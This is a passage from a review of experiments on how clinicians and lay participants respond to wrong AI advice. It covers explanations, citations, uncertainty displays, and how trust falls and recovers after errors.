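Apparent support both helps and harms because a physician who disagrees with CORA does not know which of them is right. She sees only an answer that contradicts hers and a passage that seems to support it. CORA was right in 121 of the table's 144 disagreements with apparent support, so changing her answer was usually the sensible choice. But a physician who always accepted supported answers would also give up her correct answer in the other 23. Apparent support was still a sign of accuracy, as CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% where they didn't.

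When physicians disagreed with CORA and found no support for its answer in the citations, they kept 23 of their 25 correct answers but also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases. They ended up right in 40 of these 75 disagreements, whereas accepting CORA's answer every time would have made them right in 50. Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians' judgement of the citations served them well in such cases, but these counts are less favourable. Physicians resisted wrong advice out of a general reluctance to change their answers, and only partly because they recognised errors.

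A misleading citation is often on the right topic. It may discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact that would settle the question. CORA highlighted the sentences relevant to the question or its answer options, which saved reading time but may have made a loosely related passage look more convincing. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. In practice, a respected name could make a weak citation even more persuasive.

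The physicians' ratings can't prove that citations changed their minds. They rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the passage more generously. No group saw the answers without citations. The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. However, Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised lay people's stated trust in a language model's answers, which makes a causal effect more plausible. They propose measuring this effect in physicians by pairing right and wrong answers with good citations, with citations that only match the topic, and with no citations.

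### When explanations mislead

Khanna and colleagues tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 written cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five medication options, saw advice from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and then revised their estimates. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to see the explanations, and paid all of them for accuracy. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the students in an earlier test.

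Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. When wrong advice came with an explanation, the students revised their estimates as if its source were right 79.2% of the time. They became surer of their answers even when the AI was wrong. Competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves fared worst. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, a slight net loss at the tool's error rate. Overconfident students with little knowledge gained the most.

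In a dermatology study published by Xu and colleagues in Nature Medicine in August 2026, nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin lesions with an AI. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar lesions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, the largest gain of any format. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the diagnosis alone.

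Physicians were harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), reports that their accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. However, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

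The explanations didn't make physicians more accurate, though. The AI's diagnosis alone improved their accuracy by 25.8%, and the diagnosis with an explanation improved it by 17.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which matters because higher confidence is an improvement only if it rises mainly on correct diagnoses. An earlier skin cancer study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy.

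### When explanations help

Pesapane and colleagues found that explaining AI ratings with heatmaps halved the influence of wrong ratings on six breast radiologists. The radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI ratings, and finally with both ratings and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

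AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the AI rating before making their own decision, they followed the altered, incorrect advice in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw the rating after a first reading, the figures were 33.9% and 17.2%. The least experienced pair improved most with heatmaps, following wrong advice in 20.0% of cases instead of 41.7% when the rating came first. The most experienced pair still followed wrong advice in about one in six cases with heatmaps.

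Heatmaps always came in the third reading, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the mammograms or with the AI. The researchers created errors by changing the rating, which may also have helped, because radiologists could have noticed a mismatch if the heatmap still showed what the software had originally found. When software makes a real error, its heatmap and rating come from the same mistake. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

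The largest of these experiments with specialists also supports the use of explanations, at least in one format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text, as they would in a report.

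| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Share who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

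*The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where the explanation was wrong too.*

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow GPT-4's advice. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong first choice at least twice as often as those who saw the reasoning, which supports this view. A list of five may look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation repeated GPT-4's errors no more often than those who saw the full reasoning, so the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

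GPT-4 also gave more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step (16 out of 20) than in the plain output (15) or at the top of its list (13), so part of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did best in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They note that this test leaves out cases where the advice could have made a larger difference.

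### Task, tool accuracy and reader

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they measured. The 12.2-point gain is an average over right and wrong advice, and compares radiologists who had GPT-4's help with radiologists who had none. Khanna and colleagues' 4.9-point loss covers only wrong advice, and compares wrong advice with an explanation to wrong advice without one. On average, explanations helped the students in their study too, by 3.3 points.

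The average effect of explanations depends on how often the tool is right. If explanations always raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, they would raise average accuracy with any tool that was right more than 44% of the time. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, as GPT-4 was when it reasoned step by step, the average gain would be about four points, but explanations would still lower accuracy in the one case in five where the tool was wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement and miss the errors that explanations had made more persuasive.

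The studies also differed in their readers' expertise. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scan. Lay people in the dermatology study also had a picture, but didn't know enough to tell whether the explanation described it correctly. Expertise also protected the readers in Song and colleagues' study. Khanna and colleagues' study fits this pattern least well, because explanations hurt its more competent students most when the advice was wrong. These students were competent compared with other students, however, and may have been able to follow an explanation without knowing enough to spot its errors.

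The task may matter because some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at the spot that a heatmap marks, but a student must already know the treatment guidelines to check an explanation of why one cholesterol drug is better than another. Citations should make such checks easier, but in Chanda and colleagues' study a passage on the right topic was often enough to persuade dermatology physicians to give up a correct answer. No experiment has given the same clinicians the same errors while varying only how easily they could check the explanation, so this account of the differences is plausible but not established.

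### Showing the tool's uncertainty

Khanna and colleagues found that explanations of wrong AI advice did more harm when the tool showed its uncertainty, which developers might do to avoid misleading clinicians with false certainty. About half of the students in the study saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and the rest saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without. The researchers suggest that the probabilities left students in doubt and the explanation then settled the doubt in favour of the wrong answer.

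They also estimated that the tool would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit if it gave explanations only when its confidence was in the top 15%, compared with 52% if it explained every answer. But this would work only if the tool's confidence was lower when it was wrong, and the RadLE 2.0 results show that many models don't meet this condition.

Displayed uncertainty had more mixed effects in a task where pharmacists could check the answer themselves. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to compare a photograph of a filled pill bottle with a reference image and accept or reject it. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half the pharmacists used a "black-box" version, which showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score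 line matched. The other half used an "uncertainty-aware" version, which added a histogram of the probabilities the AI gave when it identified the pills 50 times with small random changes to its network. A narrow green bar meant the AI was consistently confident, and a spread of colours meant it was not.

| Situation (number of bottles with AI advice) | Correct without AI | Correct with black-box AI | Correct with uncertainty-aware AI |
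|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rightly rejects it (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly accepts it (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI rightly accepts it (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly rejects it (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles (100) | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

*Without AI, pharmacists checked a different set of bottles, so each figure in that column covers all bottles with the wrong drug or all bottles with the right one.*

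Lester and colleagues describe the uncertainty display as a safeguard against accepting a wrong drug on bad advice. That claim depends on only 30 decisions in each group, two per pharmacist, with 23 correct in one group and 25 in the other (76.7% and 83.3%). The evidence is stronger for false alarms, where each group made 240 decisions and the uncertainty display reduced the loss of accuracy by five percentage points. Both groups still did worse on these bottles than pharmacists without AI.

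The histogram also led pharmacists to overrule the AI more often when it was right. They rejected 5.9% of the bottles it had correctly accepted, compared with 0.8% in the black-box group. Lester and colleagues think the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong and made them more cautious in general. An average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at these rates the display would lead to roughly 70 needless rejections a week instead of about ten. The true numbers would probably be lower, because almost a quarter of the bottles in the experiment contained the wrong drug, compared with a dispensing error rate of about 1.5% in practice. The researchers consider the extra checks worthwhile to keep the wrong drug from reaching a patient.

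Pharmacists with the uncertainty display were faster than those with the black-box version in every situation. They took 5.4 seconds, compared with 6.3, when the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, and 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3, when it wrongly rejected a right one. Except on these false alarms, they were also faster than pharmacists without AI, whereas those with the black-box version never were. But each group had only 15 members, and those with the uncertainty display were about seven years younger on average, so some of the difference in speed may not be due to the display.

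The same pharmacists rated their trust in the AI after every bottle, once they had learned whether their decision was correct. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that trust was higher by the end in the group with the histogram. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (P = 0.04), which can detect only an increase, but would not have been in the more usual two-sided test. Average trust across the session was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

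The histogram also made trust rise and fall more sharply from bottle to bottle. When the AI accepted a wrong drug, trust fell further among pharmacists who had seen the histogram, perhaps because a display of high certainty made the mistake look worse. One pharmacist found it useful to see the AI's doubt: "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down." However, the histogram was also spread out, signaling doubt, for 16 of the 22 wrong drugs that the AI correctly rejected. On these 22 bottles, trust rose in the black-box group and fell in the histogram group, even though the histogram group caught more of the wrong drugs.

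## How trust falls and recovers after a noticed error

An error lowers a clinician's trust in a decision aid only if the clinician notices it. A pharmacist who finds the wrong tablets in a bottle that the software approved knows at once that the software failed, but a physician whose software overstates how well a drug works in some patients may treat dozens of them without noticing the error. In experiments, physicians kept following a false classification when they had to work out the error from patients' outcomes. Pharmacists who learned the right answer after every case lost trust sharply after each of the software's mistakes and regained it slowly.

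### Errors that nobody points out

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from their patients' recoveries that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

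Patients' labels made no difference to their recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

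| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians rated the drug almost perfectly for the less sensitive group but had withheld it from nearly half of those patients. In the second, they believed a useless drug worked in both groups, and worked better in the group where the AI had predicted it would.

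A physician could not detect the error from any single patient. "Less sensitive" means that recovery is less likely, so seeing such a patient recover would not contradict the label. To find the error, she would have to remember the results for 60 patients and compare recovery rates with and without the drug in both groups. The physicians' treatment choices also made the labels look right, because they gave a drug that worked to more of the patients labeled highly sensitive. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labeled less sensitive. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the AI had been right.

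After the 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average. Those who rated it lower did not follow the labels any less. The second experiment did not include this question, so the evidence that physicians kept trusting the AI comes mainly from their treatment choices and effectiveness ratings.

The physicians knew nothing about the patients' histories, and the instructions did not say whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think many assumed it had been, and point out that doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A real patient's history might have raised doubts sooner. But the experiment made learning easier than it is in a clinic, where outcomes may take weeks to appear and other treatments affect them too.

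### Trust from one bottle to the next

The most detailed record of how clinicians' trust moves after errors comes from Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Fifty licensed American pharmacists did the same kind of bottle check as in Lester and colleagues' study, in three blocks of 100 bottles:

- In the AI-first block, the AI's verdict was on the screen from the start, with a green or red box for each feature of the pills.
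- In the AI-second block, the pharmacist decided first, and the AI appeared only if it disagreed, with a request to confirm or change the decision.
- In the control block, the pharmacist had no AI.

After every bottle in the two AI blocks, pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 ("Not at all trust") to 100 ("Completely trust"). This feedback showed them every error, whereas physicians could miss the false labels in their experiments.

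The AI was a real model with an accuracy of 98.5%. At that rate a pharmacist would have seen only one or two errors per block, so the researchers picked images that lowered its accuracy to about 79%, without altering its output. In 93% of its errors, the AI confused two pills of the same colour and shape, a mistake a person might also make.

Kim and colleagues looked for three patterns that earlier research had found mostly among non-experts doing simpler tasks. Continuity means that trust at one moment depends heavily on trust just before it. Pharmacists' trust ratings for one bottle were close to their ratings for the previous one, and the correlation weakened as the ratings grew further apart in time. Negativity bias means that failures change trust more than successes do. Trust changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct output and 15.80 points after a wrong one. Stabilisation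 means that trust changes less as people get used to a system. The change in trust shrank by about 0.04 points with each further correct output and by about 0.4 points with each further error, so the reaction to a twenty-first error would be about eight points smaller than the reaction to the first.

The two averages give a rough exchange rate between errors and correct outputs:

15.80 ÷ 2.98 ≈ 5.3

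About five correct outputs would therefore offset one error. In a simple linear model, in which every correct output adds 2.98 points and every error subtracts 15.80, trust stays level when the gains and losses are equal. If *p* is the tool's accuracy,

2.98*p* = 15.80(1 − *p*), so *p* = 15.80 ÷ 18.78 ≈ 84%

Trust would rise if the tool were right more than about 84% of the time and fall if it were right less often.

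These numbers are only illustrative. The averages measure the size of each change in trust, not its direction. Some pharmacists lowered their rating after a correct output, and the average net gain was nearer two points. With that gain and the same loss per error, about eight correct outputs would offset one error. The model also holds the size of the changes constant, but they shrank with repetition. At 79% accuracy, it predicts a loss of almost one point per bottle, or nearly the whole scale over 100 bottles. At the AI's true accuracy of 98.5%, it predicts a gain of 2.7 points per bottle, enough to move trust from the middle of the scale to the top in about 19 bottles. Neither change is likely in a pharmacist who has come to expect a certain number of errors.

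It could be reasonable for pharmacists to react more strongly to errors than to correct outputs. Suppose a pharmacist's trust rating was the AI's accuracy so far, and the AI had been right on 16 of 20 bottles, or 80%. Another correct output would raise the rating by one point, to 81%, and an error would lower it by almost four, to 76%. When a tool is usually right, an error is more informative than a correct output because it is less expected. Changes in a running average also shrink as cases accumulate, which would look like stabilisation. But a running average does not explain the size of the reaction. Pharmacists lowered their trust by far more than four points after a typical error, so they gave the latest case much more weight than its share of the record.

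The experiment may understate how sharply trust can fall after an error. Before their main analysis, the researchers removed changes in trust more than three standard deviations from the average, and some of these may have been real collapses in a pharmacist's trust. The tool's low accuracy could also have made the losses smaller, because pharmacists who saw an error on about every fifth bottle had reason to expect more and may have been less surprised than users of a tool that is almost always right.

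### False alarms that challenge a correct decision

Trust fell most when the AI rejected a bottle that contained the right drug, interrupting a pharmacist who was correct. The table shows the results for these cases.

| What the pharmacist experienced | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Correctly accepted the bottle, then the AI interrupted to disagree | −18.11 |
| Saw the AI's wrong verdict from the start | −15.97 |
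| Wrongly rejected the bottle too, so the AI did not interrupt | −10.79 |

In Rosenbacke's grid, this kind of interruption is a false conflict. Kim and colleagues suggest that it reduced trust more because the mistake was so obvious. The pharmacist had the right answer, and the AI prompted her to reconsider it. They doubt that the consequences explain the loss of trust, since wrongly rejecting a bottle takes extra time but does not harm the patient. When the pharmacist and the AI made the same mistake, the pharmacist shared the blame. Those bottles were probably also harder to judge, which would make the AI's error easier to forgive.

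A wrong verdict that interrupted pharmacists lowered trust by only about two points more than one shown from the start. The estimate for shared mistakes is imprecise (95% confidence interval −15.96 to −5.61) because pharmacists seldom rejected the right drug by themselves. In the AI-second block, disagreement always came with an interruption, so the experiment cannot show which annoyed pharmacists more.

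The counts in the paper's data table also don't match the study's design. Fifty pharmacists, each with 16 false alarms and five wrongly accepted drugs per AI block, should have produced totals of about 800 and 250. For the AI-first block, the table lists 76 false alarms and 800 wrongly accepted drugs. Even if the researchers swapped the two rows, 76 is far too few wrongly accepted drugs. The estimates above come from the paper's text, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about them and makes any comparison between false alarms and wrongly accepted drugs unreliable.

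Across all bottles, trust changed by an average of 15.78 points when the AI interrupted, 6.13 points in the AI-first block and 2.80 points when the AI silently agreed. Much of the large change after interruptions may be the ordinary reaction to errors, because an AI that speaks up only to disagree with an expert will often be wrong when it does. In the same research group's earlier experiment, pharmacists without AI were right on 91.3% of bottles. If the pharmacists here were equally accurate, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, about three in four disagreements would come from the AI's mistakes. If the AI had its true accuracy of 98.5%, most disagreements would come from the pharmacist's mistakes, and interruptions might raise trust more often than they lowered it.

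Kim and colleagues propose that the AI should interrupt clinicians only when its confidence is high. Clinicians would still see some confident false alarms, and these might damage trust more because they would be rarer.

### Whether lower trust changes decisions

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from forecasting experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Participants, who were not clinicians, chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

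The pharmacists' falling ratings look like the start of the same process, but Kim and colleagues did not analyse whether pharmacists who lost trust later overruled the AI more often. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded both trust ratings and decisions, and found that clinicians often accepted wrong advice even though they trusted it less than correct advice.

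Their participants were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each read 21 short patient descriptions with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings to get a trust score. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and won or lost ten points. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

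Half of the participants worked through one series of cases and half through another. In both, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four correct recommendations and fell to 3.56 at the wrong one. In the second, it started at 4.80 and was 3.54 at the fifth recommendation. Participants gave these ratings before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong, so trust apparently fell because they found the advice less plausible. Of the 68 participants, 28 still accepted it.

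Over the whole study, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). The rejection rate is probably too high, because participants in the second series had 45 seconds per case and the researchers counted the 50 cases where they ran out of time as rejections. Without those cases, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.1% of correct ones.

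Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted far more of the correct recommendations than of the incorrect ones. By the researchers' count, they made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. But lower trust did not reliably lead to rejection. A nurse may doubt a recommendation and still accept it because she has no better diagnosis to offer. This may have happened more often than it would among doctors, because nurses do not usually make primary care diagnoses. The difference in trust between correct and incorrect advice was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience, though the researchers treat that result as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

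The nurses' and physicians' trust did not collapse, although the AI was wrong in over half the cases. At this accuracy, the linear model of pharmacists' trust would predict a loss of about seven points out of 100 per case, enough to reach the bottom of the scale within 15 cases. Trust ended at 3.21 in the first series. In the second, it ended at 4.32, not far below where it began. The two studies asked different questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Pharmacists rated the AI after hearing that it had failed, while the nurses and physicians rated each new recommendation before they knew the answer, and a person can find a new recommendation convincing even when they think poorly of the tool.

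On the seventeenth case, the AI gave a correct recommendation after a run of wrong ones, and 53 of the 68 participants (78%) accepted it, a little below the average for correct recommendations. After more than a dozen cases with frequent errors, most participants had not turned against the AI in the way algorithm aversion would predict. But the cases came in a fixed order, so the result may reflect that particular case more than participants' willingness to forgive. The cases were simple. GPT-4 had drafted them with a 2010 medical textbook as a reference, and a single physician had approved them.

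### After a run of confident errors

A single error may reduce trust only briefly, but several confident errors in a row can reduce it for longer. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Their participants were online volunteers, not clinicians. For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on that decision. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know or look up the answers and had only the confidence score to guide them.

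Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence score was informative, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw 60 such answers. Another group saw ten, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. Participants learned the right answer after each bet.

Participants who saw the five confident errors bet an average of five cents and made the right call 78% of the time, compared with seven cents and 89% in the other group. A third group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, and their bets also fell, but by less. The AI behaved identically in all three groups over the last 45 questions, but participants who had seen misleading scores made less use of the useful signal it gave. They won 4.0 cents per question after the confident errors and 4.2 after the underconfident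 answers, compared with 5.2 for those who saw no misleading scores.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Right calls up to question 40 | Right calls after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
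| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

One error had no statistically significant effect on participants' bets. Three or more errors lowered bets, but bets fell no further after five. Participants who saw nine errors regained much of their ability to judge the AI's answers, with correct judgments rising from 72% to 84%, but their bets barely rose. They remained reluctant to act on the AI's answers even when they could tell the answers were right. In a clinic, a radiologist with the same reluctance would read the software's scores correctly but still order a second scan to be safe.

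Participants also trusted the AI less on other kinds of question. When it made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other kind, so participants partly recognised that the errors were limited to one kind. A clinician might trust a chest X-ray reader less on fractures after it missed several pneumonias, even though its record on fractures was unchanged.

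A bet is an imperfect measure of trust, because a participant could also bet ten cents that the AI was wrong. Small bets reflect uncertainty about when to believe the AI, which affects reliance more than a general opinion of it does. The game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction to an error. They also note that a mistaken cancer diagnosis has more serious consequences than a lost bet. Clinicians can usually look at the scan or the patient, so they depend less on the tool's score than these participants did.

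### When the error comes and how serious it is

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when a single error occurred and how severe it was. The 364 online participants, who were not recruited as clinicians, played either military operators looking for security threats or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and this error came first, last or at a random point. Earlier volunteers had judged whether the error was severe. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

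Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image contained a severe error, compared with 3.35 when it contained a mild one. One participant remarked, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military role, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error at all. In the moderator role, the fall was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. With 16 groups of only about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a real effect among the moderators. The combined effect of timing and severity was also no longer significant when the researchers excluded the groups that saw no errors.

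Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of timing mainly to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. A simpler explanation that fits the pharmacists' results is that late errors may have looked worse only because participants rated their trust before it could recover. An error on the first image was followed by thirteen correct classifications, more than the five or eight needed to offset an error at the pharmacists' average rates, while an error on the last image was followed by none. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would have had to ask participants to rate their trust again after another dozen correct classifications.

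The order of results can therefore distort an evaluation of a clinical tool. A hospital that surveys its radiologists the day after the software misses a cancer will probably record lower trust than it would have a month earlier or later, even with the same software and error rate. The study's findings on severity are harder to apply to clinical work. Its false alarms ranged from trivial to alarming, but participants faced no consequences, and it did not include missed threats, the closest equivalent to a missed tumour.

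### Apologies, promises and better performance

Once an AI has lost people's trust, better performance restores some of it. A message from the AI's makers can restore more, whether or not it is true. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) showed this with 300 online participants, again not recruited as clinicians. Half judged an AI's identification of animals, and half judged its identification of shapes. Some items were familiar, such as a cat or a circle, and others were obscure animals or invented shapes that participants could not identify. Participants received no feedback, so they could catch the AI's errors only on familiar items.

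The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set. After the second set, average trust had fallen from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals and from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes. Before the last set, four-fifths of the participants read one of four messages, in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated, and the rest read no message.

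When performance improved without any message, trust recovered only partly. Announcing an update worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, for both animals and shapes. It also raised trust above its level before performance dropped. An apology was the second most effective message and did significantly better than a denial, which was the least effective of the four. A promise made little difference.

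The AI's accuracy in the last ten trials was the same in every group, so the differences came entirely from the messages. Participants who read about an update ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, when it was just as accurate. The message therefore restored trust but failed to calibrate it. The update was fictitious, and the researchers added a six-second pause to make it convincing. In a hospital, a real update gives clinicians a reason to test the software again, because its performance may have improved or worsened, as Clauser warned about mammography. An announcement that restores trust before anyone has run those tests could make clinicians less watchful when they need to be more so.

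The experiment also showed how people judge advice they cannot check. Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item when it had just identified a familiar one correctly, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, an acceptance rate of 50% would rise to about 62%. A general practitioner might likewise judge a tool's advice on a rare disease by how well it handles sore throats and rashes. This works only if the tool's accuracy on common conditions predicts its accuracy on rare ones. Otherwise, Pareek and colleagues warn, it can lead to unwarranted trust or distrust.

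Explanations have a weaker record of repairing trust, at least after serious errors. Freel and colleagues cite a study of a social robot in which attempts to repair trust, including explanations, largely failed when the robot's mistake had serious consequences. Improving a system does not always restore trust either. Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes fell while a system was becoming more reliable, and people who had started with a poor system were slow to trust it again. If the same is true of clinicians, they may still distrust a tool that their hospital introduced before it was ready, even after the software is fixed.

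Very little of this research concerns health care. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published by March 2024 and found only five that dealt with trust after an AI's error, with conflicting results. In two, patients felt that people can learn from mistakes in a way that AI cannot, which would make an AI's errors harder to forgive. Another compared an AI with a human adviser and found no difference in how far trust recovered after a failure.

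Larger reviews do not show how trust recovers over longer periods either. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies published by October 2025, of which 57 measured trust, 41 of them through self-report. Most of the 140 measured short-term performance on a task. The experiments on recovery are even shorter. Participants spent about 14 minutes on the trust-repair study, with the bad spell and the recovery only a few minutes apart. In practice, a clinician may go weeks between serious errors, hear about colleagues' experiences in the meantime, and have to explain an error to a patient. Mertz and colleagues mention only one study of physicians on this point. It suggests that the effects can last, because bad experiences with earlier technology kept some physicians from trusting new AI tools at all.

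## What wrong outputs do to clinicians' thinking and feelings

A wrong output can change how clinicians think about a case before they recognise the error. Once they do, they may become frustrated, check more, feel guilty or worry about blame. Experiments have covered the effects before recognition fairly well. Evidence on the later reactions comes mostly from interviews and surveys, and the research on guilt and regret concerns errors that did not involve AI.

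### Anchoring, confirmation bias and reduced search

In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old smoker has a cough, a fever and recent weight loss. His chest X-ray shows a hazy patch low in the right lung and a small nodule near the top of the left, and both are cancer. The AI marks only the patch, reports pneumonia and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. This output could lead a radiologist to make any of three mistakes.

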